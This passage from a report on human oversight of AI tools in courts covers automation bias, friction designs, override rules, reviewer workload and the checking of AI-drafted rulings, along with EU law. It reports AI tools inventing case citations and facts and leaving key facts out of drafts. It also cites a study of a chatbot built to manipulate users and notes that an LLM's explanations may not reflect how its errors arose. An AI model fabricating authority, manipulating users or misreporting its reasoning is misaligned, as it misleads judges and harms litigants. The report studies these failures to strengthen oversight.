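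An explanation is therefore most useful when it lets reviewers see what is wrong with a bad recommendation much faster than they could do the work themselves. The Default Assistant's link from a payment date to its source page does this, because reviewers can compare the date with the page. If the explanation is a paragraph about why a defendant is likely to miss court, reviewers have to weigh the whole case again to check it.

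Reasons can increase over-reliance when they sound convincing whether or not the answer is right. An LLM's reasons often do, and they give no obvious sign when the answer is wrong. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give LLMs in decisions, cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of LLM answers.

Expertise gives only limited protection against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on tutoring decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly on 66% of questions and lay people on 75.5%. When the AI also gave written reasoning, the study found no significant difference between the groups.

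Richer displays can also change how often people follow advice without making them better at choosing which advice to follow. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this result. Its participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

#### Pointing to the evidence

A tool can also direct the reader to the source instead of presenting arguments for a conclusion. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. They randomly assigned the students to receive a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither. Darker highlighting marked words that had more influence on the AI's summary.

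| Help given | Effect on time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,338 seconds on average for all three complaints | No significant difference between any of the four groups, which averaged between 85.4% and 87.7% |
| Summary only | No significant change | |
| Highlighting only | 941 seconds, about 30% less | |
| Both | Faster than no help, but slower than highlighting alone | |

Neither kind of help changed the students' opinions of how strong the claims were. In a parallel study, highlighting did not draw readers away from particular sections of the document, though marking only some passages carries that risk.

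But the experiment used only complaints for which two attorneys had both rated the AI's summary fit to publish, which was true of 58 in a sample of 100. It therefore shows that good highlighting saves time, but not whether students would have noticed a misleading summary or an important passage that the highlighting missed.

The wording of advice can also affect whether people adopt its bias. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between sending medical help and sending the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. Recommendations from a biased system led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged features of the case, without recommending a response, their decisions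 remained unbiased.

For a bail judge, the equivalent would be a flag such as "two missed hearings on record" instead of the recommendation "detain". But the participants in that experiment started out unbiased, so keeping their original decisions was a good result. A court that bought its tool because its judges were inconsistent would want some of their decisions to change, and flags may be too weak to achieve that.

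*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes replacing the single recommendation with help in weighing the hypotheses a decision-maker is considering. In a bail decision, the screen might list the recorded facts that favour release beside those that favour detention. The argument is conceptual, so a court that wanted to use this design would have to test it.

### Deliberate friction

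Medicine and aviation use checklists and compulsory pauses to stop people from acting on their first impression. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for similar steps in software. Their use with AI advice goes back largely to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants in that study looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals and suggested a replacement.

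Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

When the AI was wrong, people without friction accepted the wrong ingredient 64% of the time and found the right one 8% of the time. With friction, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so friction recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly. Another group had no friction but was told when the AI was unsure, and it did no better than people given a plain explanation.

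Over all the meals, friction made almost no difference: people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. It must therefore have cost them some right answers when the AI was correct. The averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. If friction gains 19 points when the tool is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, and *e* is the tool's error rate, friction improves accuracy when

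19*e* > 5(1 − *e*), or *e* > 5/24, which is about 21%

On these figures, a court whose tool is wrong in one case in ten would lose accuracy by slowing every decision. If accepting a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the error rate at which slowing every decision breaks even drops to about 8%. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, and people may respond differently to a better tool. Still, the calculation supports slowing decisions only in the kinds of case where the tool often errs or where accepting a wrong recommendation does serious harm.

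Later results are mixed. *First Impressions* cites a study of diabetes prediction in which adding guided reflection to explanations reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. In two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, these reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation but worked less well than full explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory would predict the weaker effect, because a partial explanation is harder to check than a full one.

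Friction can also fail to help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices. People who got no warning followed its steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those warned at the moment of the attempt. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the study found no benefit over having no warning, though with only 30 people in each group it could have missed a small effect. The same paper cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies.

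Friction takes time and irritates people. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' research found the software more complex when it included friction, and people tended to prefer the designs with which they performed worse when the advice was wrong. A court should therefore not choose a design by asking judges which one they like. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much interruption can tire people and lower their performance. Friction has stopped working when judges paste the same sentence into every box, or when most of them click "accept" in the first second after a compulsory wait ends.

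### Rules for departing from the advice

A court can let judges depart from a recommendation freely, ask them for written reasons, or require a second person's approval. RisCanvi uses the strictest of these rules, requiring a different person to validate any change to its rating. Officials disagree with the rating 3.2% of the time. The approval rule may be part of why they disagree so rarely, but we can't separate its effect from other causes using that figure alone. The child welfare staff who resisted wrong scores did so under a similar rule.

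Many systems would ask for reasons only when someone departs from the advice, which seems sensible because departures are the exceptions. It also makes agreement the easier choice. Suppose a judge thinks there is a probability *r* that a recommendation is wrong, and would spend *V* minutes of her own time to make a decision right instead of wrong. Departing gives the right decision with probability *r*, and agreeing gives it with probability 1 − *r*, so departing is worth (2*r* − 1)*V* minutes more to her. If it also costs her *c* extra minutes of work, she will depart only when

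(2*r* − 1)*V* > *c*, or *r* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*V*)

With *V* at 30 minutes, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Extra minutes for departing | How likely the recommendation must be to be wrong before she departs |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons, or the same reasons either way | 0 | More than 50% |
| Six minutes of reasons for departures only | 6 | More than 60% |
| The same reasons and twelve minutes to get approval | 18 | More than 80% |

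Under the second rule, a judge who thinks a recommendation is 55% likely to be wrong will follow it anyway. The effect is larger in cases she thinks matter less. If she would spend only ten minutes to get a small debt claim right, six minutes of writing is enough to make her follow the recommendation unless she thinks it is more than 80% likely to be wrong. The model leaves out blame and habit, which also affect judges.

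Asking judges for equal reasons whether they follow the score or depart from it removes this tilt and need not take longer. If judges depart in 18 cases out of 100, as they did in the mid-Atlantic bail court, and spend six minutes explaining each departure, they spend 108 minutes in total. Writing one sentence in all 100 cases, at a minute each, takes 100 minutes. Judges may start writing "I agree with the score" by rote, so the sentence should name a fact from the case, though the *AI Watchdog* result suggests that requiring people to write something does not always make them think.

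Some courts may want to discourage overrides by making them take extra work. Most judges in that bail court did worse than the algorithm, so fewer overrides would probably have helped. Extra work discourages the least confident overrides first, which is useful if the judges who feel surest are also right more often. But it can also discourage a judge who is short of time from making an override based on a hospital letter.

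A court could instead require reasons for every detention, whatever the tool recommended. This would tilt decisions towards release, which a court may prefer because the person in jail bears most of the harm from a mistake.

A sudden drop in overrides after a court introduces a new rule, with no improvement in the tool, suggests that reviewers are accepting the advice to avoid paperwork. If a second person must sign off and approves almost everything, that step may be only a formality.

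### How many cases one person can review

A judge with 100 matters in a four-hour morning has 2.4 minutes for each. The next table compares this with how long real checks have taken. The times for checking summaries come from a study by Norkute and colleagues, described by Nielsen and colleagues, in which two legally trained editors checked one-sentence AI summaries of complaints.

| Task | Minutes per case | Cases in four hours |
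|---|---|---|
| Checking a one-sentence summary, with highlighting | 1.4 | 173 |
| Checking a one-sentence summary, without highlighting | 2.5 | 97 |
| Seven default judgment requirements, with AI recommendations | A little over 4 | About 55 |
| Reading a complaint and answering questions, with highlighting | 5.2 | 45 |
| Reading a complaint and answering questions, without help | 7.4 | 32 |

Checking a single sentence against its source would fill nearly the whole slot, leaving no time to hear the parties or write an order. The checking times come from editors and students. Judges may read faster, but their files are more complicated.

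The number of cases that one person can review is

Cases = minutes available / (minutes to hear and decide a case + minutes to check the advice)

If a judge takes nine minutes to hear and decide a bail case and three more to check the advice, that judge can handle 20 cases in four hours without a break. Handling 100 cases in the same four hours would take five judges. One judge would need 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks, to handle 1,000 recommendations, the number in Vos's prediction.

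If a court insists that a reviewer handle 100 cases in 240 minutes, she can review only some of them properly. Glancing at every case for 1.5 minutes takes 150 minutes and leaves 90. A full review takes 10.5 minutes more than a glance, so she can do eight. For most purposes the tool has decided the other 92, and the court should say so when it reports how much human oversight it has.

Before a court decides how many cases to put on a list, it should time a few careful people reviewing its own files. The software can then record when a judge opens each file and when she signs. If the typical interval is shorter than the time it takes to read the first page, judges are probably not carrying out the review.

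### A protocol for one bail decision

This protocol applies these choices to the 22-year-old accused of stealing a car. The minutes are assumptions.

| Step | In this case | Minutes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge reads the file with the scores hidden, and both lawyers confirm the nine facts behind them | Everyone agrees that he missed a hearing last year | 3 | Only reasonable |
| She hears the parties and asks about the facts that could matter most | He was in hospital, and his lawyer produces the discharge letter | 5 | Only reasonable |
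| She records a provisional decision and how sure she is | Release with text reminders, fairly sure | 1 | Experiments show that this protects the provisional view, with mixed evidence on the final one |
| The screen shows the scores, how often people with those scores missed court or were arrested, and links to the record behind each fact | 4 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest, for which the county recommends weekly reporting | 1 | Indirect experimental support for links that are quick to check; the frequencies are only reasonable |
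| The lawyers respond to the scores, and she looks for what explains any difference from her own view | The missed hearing supplied 2 of his 4 points for missing court and 1 of his 7 for a new arrest | 1 | Only reasonable |
| She decides and records one sentence of reasons, whether or not she follows the recommendation | Release with text reminders, because the letter explains the missed hearing | 1 | Only reasonable, and based on the arithmetic of effort |
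| A second judge reviews the case the same day if the first has jailed someone against the recommendation | Not needed | 0 | Only reasonable: Agudo and colleagues propose outside review of disagreements but did not test it |

The lawyers need to see the scores before the hearing so that they can prepare, but they shouldn't mention them until the judge has recorded her provisional decision. A benefits office could follow the same order, with a phone call to the claimant in place of the hearing.

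The points for the missed hearing already reflect an average across people with good excuses and people with none, so the judge shouldn't simply subtract them and look up a new score. The letter is a reason to think the defendant is safer than the score suggests, but it doesn't show by how much.

The scores may also lead her to set stricter conditions, if she had underestimated how often people with similar records miss court. If she adds weekly reporting for that reason, her explanation should say so: "I had planned text reminders, but people with these scores miss court more often than I had assumed." His lawyer then knows what to challenge, and the court can count how often the scores led to stricter conditions.

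## Checking summaries, research and draft rulings written by AI

In the bail protocol, two lawyers can confirm the nine facts behind a score in about three minutes, but a twelve-page draft ruling takes much longer to check. It may contain fifteen citations and forty statements about the evidence, all worded with the same confidence, and any of them may be wrong. Spot checks work badly on such a draft. If one of the fifteen citations is false and the judge looks up five, she has a one-in-three chance of finding it.

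Omissions are harder to find because a draft that leaves out a witness can read smoothly and give reasons that fit its result. A judge who confirms every sentence can still sign a wrong ruling if the draft left out a fact that would have changed the outcome.

### Kinds of error and how to catch them

Invented authority is the best-known kind of error. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer* (2026) describes a family case in which a father's lawyer opposed a protective order for his son. The lawyer's brief cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, with a volume and page number, but no such case existed at that citation. The mother's lawyer found a real case of the same name in a different volume, but it concerned a change of custody. A clerk who searched only for the name could have found that case and wrongly accepted the citation.

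The same brief misstated a real statute. It argued that the mother had to show a reasonable fear of immediate bodily harm, although the statute lists four kinds of abuse, any of which is enough. A reviewer would have to read the statute to see the mistake, not just look it up to confirm that it exists.

A single document can contain both kinds of error. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, an arbitrator's award of August 2025 cited three court cases, an arbitral award and an academic article that did not exist, along with a real labour tribunal decision that did not support the point. A database search would have exposed the five invented sources but not the problem with the real decision.

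The table uses an age discrimination claim to show what each check can find.

| Error | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | The draft cites an appeal decision that no court issued | Look up the volume and page in a legal database, outside the tool that wrote the draft |
| Real authority misquoted or misapplied | The decision exists, but the employee won it | Open the decision and read the passage and the outcome |
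| Invented fact | The draft quotes a manager who never gave evidence | Trace each factual statement to a page in the file |
| Missing fact | The draft leaves out an email calling the employee "too old" | Compare the draft with a list of key facts made before reading it |
| Slanted framing | The employer "explained" and the employee "alleged", though both gave sworn evidence | Read the draft from the losing side and see whether it answers that side's best argument |

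A clerk can do the first three checks by going through the draft line by line. The last two require someone who knows the file, because a draft can fail them without stating anything false.

### Error rates in recent tests

Error rates published before 2025 mostly describe models that vendors have since replaced, so a court shouldn't use them to judge a product on sale now. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports more recent rates, from a trial that gave 22 volunteer judges access to nine specialised AI tools between December 2025 and March 2026. Five tools each answered questions from a single legal text, such as the Civil Code or an internal handbook on family law. The court blocked these five from browsing the web and from drawing on the model's general knowledge.

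Court staff put ten questions to each of the five. All 50 answers quoted the expected passage word for word, but only 31 were complete. Complete answers ranged from eight in ten for the Bankruptcy Act to four in ten for the family law handbook. Restricting a tool to a trusted text can therefore prevent most invented law but still leave many answers incomplete.

The test was small and fairly lenient. The staff wrote and scored the questions themselves, and they could ask a follow-up when the first answer was incomplete, so a judge who asked only once might have got a less complete answer. Even 50 correct quotations out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

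A sixth tool, which corrected the format of citations, got nine out of ten right and invented an author's first name in the tenth. About 91% of the user ratings for that tool were positive, and the court suspects that users may not notice rare errors. Four of the 19 judges who answered the final survey disagreed that the tools' answers needed significant verification, although the pilot's rules required judges to verify everything.

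None of these figures applies to a commercial product that searches a whole country's case law. Most of the Quebec judges thought one such tool, the CAIJ Companion, was more reliable for legal research than the court's own tools, but that is an opinion rather than an error rate. The assistant in the default judgment experiment had to apply rules to evidence as well as find text, and misjudged about 7% of the requirements when it worked alone.

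### Two federal orders that skipped review

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Both later explained what had happened in letters for Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case against the drug company CorMedix without permission and without telling anyone, which broke both the judge's policy and the law school's. The judge's opinion in the case went onto the public docket on 30 June. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reported that on 22 July defence lawyers pointed out errors, including misstated outcomes and holdings in three real cases.

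Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" for a temporary restraining order. The court issued the order on 20 July and replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. The original order cited evidence that was not in the record and sworn declarations by people who did not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

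Both judges said that draft opinions in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but that staff had docketed an early draft before any of that review. Wingate called it "a lapse in human oversight". Neither said whether he had read the draft before the court issued it.

If their accounts are right, these cases show that an order could be issued without the review, but not whether the review would have caught the errors. A filing system that rejects any order without a recorded review would make that impossible, whereas telling staff to be more careful would not. In both cases, lawyers in the litigation found the mistakes, which a person without a lawyer would have been less likely to do.

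The judges chose different remedies. Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft before it reaches him, and a printed copy of each cited case is attached to the final version. The printouts expose invented cases and make misquotations easy to spot, but they would not have exposed declarations by people who weren't in the case. The second clerk can find those only by checking the draft against the record.

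Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one and strengthened his review policy. A written ban is clearer, but the intern had already ignored two prohibitions. A court that relies on a ban still has to check drafts in case someone has broken it. The federal courts' interim guidance is more permissive. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the guidance recommends that users independently verify everything AI generates.

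### Fake cases that came from the lawyers

A court can also adopt AI errors without using AI. In a dispute over visits to a dog, the ex-wife's lawyer cited two cases that did not exist, and the ex-husband's lawyer didn't notice. When the court commissioner ruled against the ex-husband, she asked his lawyer to draft the order. He included both cases, and she approved it. He discovered the problem only on appeal, and the ex-wife's lawyer responded by insisting that both cases were "valid, published precedents".

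In March 2026, the California Court of Appeal left the order in place. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) explains that the court held the ex-husband had lost the right to complain because his lawyer had failed to raise the problem and had submitted the citations himself. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* reports that the court imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyer who had repeatedly cited the cases. The court also said that both courts and parties must verify that the citations in all orders are genuine.

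Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* describes how a false citation gains credibility as it moves through a lawsuit. In one dispute between ex-spouses, the ex-husband's lawyer cited two fake cases in his proposed order, one of which had already appeared in the ex-wife's declaration. The commissioner could easily have taken the lawyer's use of them as confirmation that they were real.

In the protective order case, the mother's lawyer told the court before it ruled that the father's brief cited a fictitious case and misstated a statute. The judge's decision still copied that part of the brief word for word, including a spacing error, except that it replaced the mother's name with "Mother". The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in May 2026. It isn't clear that AI produced the false citation, but the court's failure would have been the same if a person had made it up.

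There is similar uncertainty about a Quebec judgment reported in 2026. In March, the newspaper La Presse found that the judgment cited case law that did not exist, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The judgment, in a commercial fraud case, was for more than $120 million. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that the defendants have appealed, alleging that the decision relies on fake Supreme Court of Canada cases, but that nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. The appeal could determine whether the cases exist without establishing where they came from.

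### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

These incidents show how review fails, but not how often it fails or whether judges gain enough from AI to justify the extra checking. A large experiment in Pakistan gives better evidence about the gains. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) studied 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, in 118 trial courts. Only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with LLMs beforehand.

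The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes by keyword, gives the model the ten best-matching passages, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The researchers instructed the model to cite only cases it has received. This makes invented cases less likely, but a keyword search can still miss a relevant decision that uses different words.

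| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six 90-minute online lectures on using the tool for research, summaries and drafting, with practice in checking its sources |
| General training | 180 | Yes | A course on technology and law, including the limits and biases of AI |
| Comparison | 182 | No | The same general course |

Judges who received targeted training used JudgeGPT four times as much as judges who had the tool but took only the general course, and they were more likely to keep using it.

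Courts with more of these judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases per district a year, or 6.3% above the average of about 29,200. At the 25th percentile of exposure, it was 616 cases. Judges who had the tool did not report spending systematically more time on research or administration, so longer hours don't seem to explain the difference.

#### How firm the 6.3% is

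The court records count cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues had to compare changes in districts with more trained judges to changes in districts with fewer. The districts looked similar beforehand, but the number of judges who enrolled in each was not random, so this comparison may be less reliable than one between individual judges.

The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, gives another reason for caution. The trial began with 979 judges, and a further 580 joined in a second random draw in October 2024. That draw assigned 218 to targeted training and 362 to the other two groups, the same total as the 180 and 182 in the table. All of the first 979 therefore seem to have been in the targeted training group, and only the later 580 could have been assigned to another group. The researchers report that judges in different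 waves had similar characteristics and that each wave gave broadly similar estimates.

The case figures also cover too short a period to show whether judges check less carefully once they are used to the tool. The court records end in 2024, and the 218 judges took their course in December 2024 and January 2025, so the extra cases must come mainly from the earlier judges, over less than a year of use.

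#### What judges asked it to do

Judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and help with writing. Targeted training shifted use towards improving text and summarising, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify. A judge who asks for a clearer version of her own paragraph can compare the two in a minute. A summary of a long file is harder to check, because she has to know the file to see what is missing.

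The shift was in the proportions of different kinds of request. Trained judges used the tool four times as much, so the share of open-ended questions would have to fall by three-quarters just to keep the number of those questions the same. A court that copies the training should track both the number and the share of hard-to-check answers its judges receive.

#### What the quality measures miss

The faster courts did not appear to produce worse decisions. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly and the quality of written opinions improved slightly, though neither measure shows whether the decisions were correct.

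People appeal when they notice a problem, can afford to challenge it and expect to win. The ex-husband in the dog case noticed the fake citations too late. A fluent opinion may also persuade the losing side that an appeal is hopeless, even if the opinion leaves out that side's best argument. Better writing would then lower the appeal rate without making decisions more accurate. Mixon adds in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* that an appeal court can't properly review a decision that rests on cases that don't exist.

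The mix of cases can also change the appeal rate. Suppose a district resolves 29,200 cases a year and 584 of them, or 20 per 1,000, are appealed. JudgeGPT then helps its judges clear 1,848 extra uncontested cases. There are still 584 appeals, but now from 31,048 cases, so the rate falls to 18.8 per 1,000 even though the quality of the decisions hasn't changed.

The trial measured writing using about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted through the course. GPT compared opinions by the same judge from before and after the trial on clarity, facts and legal reasoning. Two Pakistani lawyers then compared a set of these pairs without knowing which opinion came from before the trial. GPT agreed with their combined view 70.6% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73%).

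This is reasonable evidence that the opinions read better. But an opinion can present its facts clearly and still omit the one that mattered, and a reader who has only the opinion can't tell that it is missing. To measure whether the opinions are correct, the courts would need a panel to re-decide closed files, as they would to count errors by group.

### Tentative rulings in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing Learned Hand, software that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings in a judge's own writing style. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that the judge can change after hearing the parties. About half a dozen civil judges have access to the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The contract costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027.

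The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before adopting it. Learned Hand's chief executive says the software checks every sentence of an order against its sources and links to them. If it works as he describes, this should catch many false citations, but it would miss anything the draft has left out.

Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, accepts that AI could save time on repetitive motions but objects to using it to draft rulings. He argues that a draft will influence a judge who has not yet reached her own view. A judge outside the pilot, speaking anonymously, said that the AI's answer becomes a reference point even for someone who rejects it. This effect is called anchoring. The experiments on early advice suggest that the concern is justified, although they tested ratings rather than drafts.

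The court replies that judges have long relied on research attorneys and law clerks for summaries, research and drafting. That is true, but it doesn't answer Hochman, who says that a clerk's tentative ruling also greatly influences the judge. If he is right, courts already accept this influence from people, but that is no reason to think that software influences judges less.

The comparison between AI and clerks works well on responsibility for the result, because a judge who signs either one's draft without checking it has failed in the same way. Clerks can also be careless or biased, and few link every sentence to its source.

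An LLM's work is harder for a judge to check than a clerk's. If a witness is missing from a draft, she can ask the clerk why, and he can say that he forgot or thought the witness unimportant. An LLM will also give a reason, but it generates that reason as it does any other text, and it may not describe how the omission happened. After a few months, the judge also knows that one clerk is weak on damages and another overstates precedents. She can learn an LLM's weaknesses too, but the vendor can change the model overnight, and what she has learned may no longer apply.

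Scale matters more, because a clerk might give the judge two drafts a week to check, while software can produce fifty. A clerk's blind spot affects one judge's cases, but Learned Hand's chief executive says that courts in ten states use the product, so a blind spot in it could affect all of them. A draft that imitates the judge's own style may make matters worse by giving her less reason to read slowly.

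Publishing the tentative ruling before the hearing would guard against omissions, because the losing side could tell the judge what the draft missed. This works only if the judge listens, and the judge in the protective order case did not.

### Checking a draft ruling

The following procedure applies these lessons to an invented case. A landlord sues a tenant for four months' rent at $1,200 a month. The tenant says that the heating was broken in January and February. The file contains the lease, the rent ledger, a text message about the heating that she sent the landlord on 3 January, and the landlord's invoice for a repair on 1 March. The tool produces this draft:

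1. The tenant owes $4,800 for January to April.
2. Under *Harper v. Lowe*, a court may reduce rent for broken heating only if the tenant complained by letter.
3. *Dunn v. Castle* confirms that a text message is not enough.
4. The tenant claims that the heating failed, but she sent no letter.
5. The landlord is entitled to the full amount.

| Step | Who does it | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening the draft, write down a provisional outcome and the points that any ruling must address | Judge | Half rent for January and February; the text message, the repair invoice and the landlord's argument about letters |
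| Look up every citation by volume and page, outside the drafting tool | Clerk | *Harper* exists and *Dunn* does not |
| Read the relevant passage of each real authority | Clerk, then the judge for any case that decides the outcome | *Harper* accepts any notice that reaches the landlord; the tenant in that case happened to send a letter |
| Trace each factual statement to the file | Clerk | The ledger supports $4,800, and both sides agree that she sent no letter |
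| Compare the draft with the judge's list | Judge | The text message and the invoice are missing |
| Read the draft from the losing side | Judge | "Claims" makes the broken heating sound doubtful, although the landlord's own invoice supports it |
| Ask whether the remaining reasons support the result | Judge | They don't, and she orders $3,600 |
| Record the checks before the filing system will accept the ruling | Clerk and judge | Nobody can issue an early draft by mistake |

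Sentence 4 would pass a check of facts against sources, because the tenant does claim that the heating failed, and she did not send a letter. The judge can find what is wrong with it only by comparing it with her own list. She should make that list before reading the draft, or she may leave out the same things the draft does.

If a citation turns out to be false, the judge should delete it and reconsider every conclusion that depended on it, as she does here once *Dunn* is gone. Asking the tool whether *Dunn* is real wouldn't be a reliable check, because the tool could invent a summary of the case. A second company's model may make the same mistakes as the first, as all six models did on the contracts they misread. When a party says a citation is false, someone should look it up before the judge does anything else with the draft.

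The tool saves time only if checking the draft takes less time than writing the ruling. For the twelve-page draft with fifteen citations and forty factual statements, suppose each citation takes four minutes to read in context, each statement takes one minute to trace, and the judge's own steps take twenty minutes. Checking then takes two hours. The draft saves an hour if she and her clerk would otherwise need three hours to research and write the ruling, but adds half an hour if they would need only 90 minutes.

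## Who answers for the decision and how it can be challenged

If the judge in the rent case had signed the draft unchanged, the tenant would have owed $1,200 too much. A vendor built the software that invented a case, a court bought the software, and a clerk might have skipped the search that would have shown the case didn't exist. But only the judge's name would appear on the order, and the tenant could challenge the mistake only if she learned of it. The law has to settle who is responsible for what, and what the losing party is entitled to know.

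### What the EU AI Act asks of courts

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" uses, which the Act lists in an annex. The list covers software intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case, and similar software in arbitration. Statewatch's *Annex I* shows that it also covers tools for examining asylum, visa and residence applications. The preamble, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*, explains that bias, errors and opacity in court tools can affect the right to a fair trial.

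These duties do not apply yet. Vixio's *Regulatory Influencer* gave 2 August 2026 as their starting date. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, has moved that date to 2 December 2027.

A tool on the list is not classed as high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* quotes the conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or improving work that a person has already finished. The vendor makes the first assessment, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) call self-assessment. The table shows some examples from the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

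| What the tool does | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, even in a small claim | Yes | It helps apply the law to the facts and comes close to the decision |
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | Yes | This is part of the judge's core task |
| Searches case law by keyword | No | It is a search engine |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | No | It organises material without evaluating it |
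| Proofreads a finished judgment | No | It improves work that a person has already done |
| Compares a finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft missed | No | It checks the judge's work without suggesting answers |

Judge Rodriguez's timeline would therefore fall outside the category, even though a dismissed employee could lose her case if the timeline omitted one email. The classification depends on what the tool is for, so it is a poor guide to how carefully a judge should check the output. Vendors can't avoid it by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules. If software extracts facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for the ruling, the Commission assesses these functions together.

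General chatbots fit this scheme awkwardly because their makers do not design them for judging. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can become subject to the maker's duties, so a court that used ChatGPT to draft rulings might have to answer for its design as well. A points table such as the PSA may not count as AI, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a clerk can add up the PSA by hand.

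The European Commission's *Article 14* requires vendors to design high-risk tools so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any situation, and stop the system. The vendor must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act requires a second person to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so one judge may act alone on a draft ruling.

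Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty to make people aware of automation bias falls on the vendor, while the bias arises in the organisation that uses the tool. A vendor cannot give a judge more time or fewer cases. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove that someone relied too much on the tool, and for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" but does not say how to measure this, so a vendor might claim that a warning on the screen is enough.

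The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the organisation that uses the tool, usually the court administration, its own duties. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the tool, and if the tool appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the tool's use and inform the vendor and the regulator. It must tell people when a high-risk tool on the annex's list makes or assists in a decision about them. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months. An appeal may still be pending after six months, but the court can keep the logs until the last deadline for an appeal has passed.

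*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the Act for specifying too little about how an organisation should arrange oversight and nothing about how long it should last. The paper also points out that the Act does not directly regulate liability, so proving a breach of these duties would not settle who compensates the tenant.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law already applies to decisions made with AI or with simple formulas. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate directive with a similar rule covers criminal courts.

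A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union usually called SCHUFA. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

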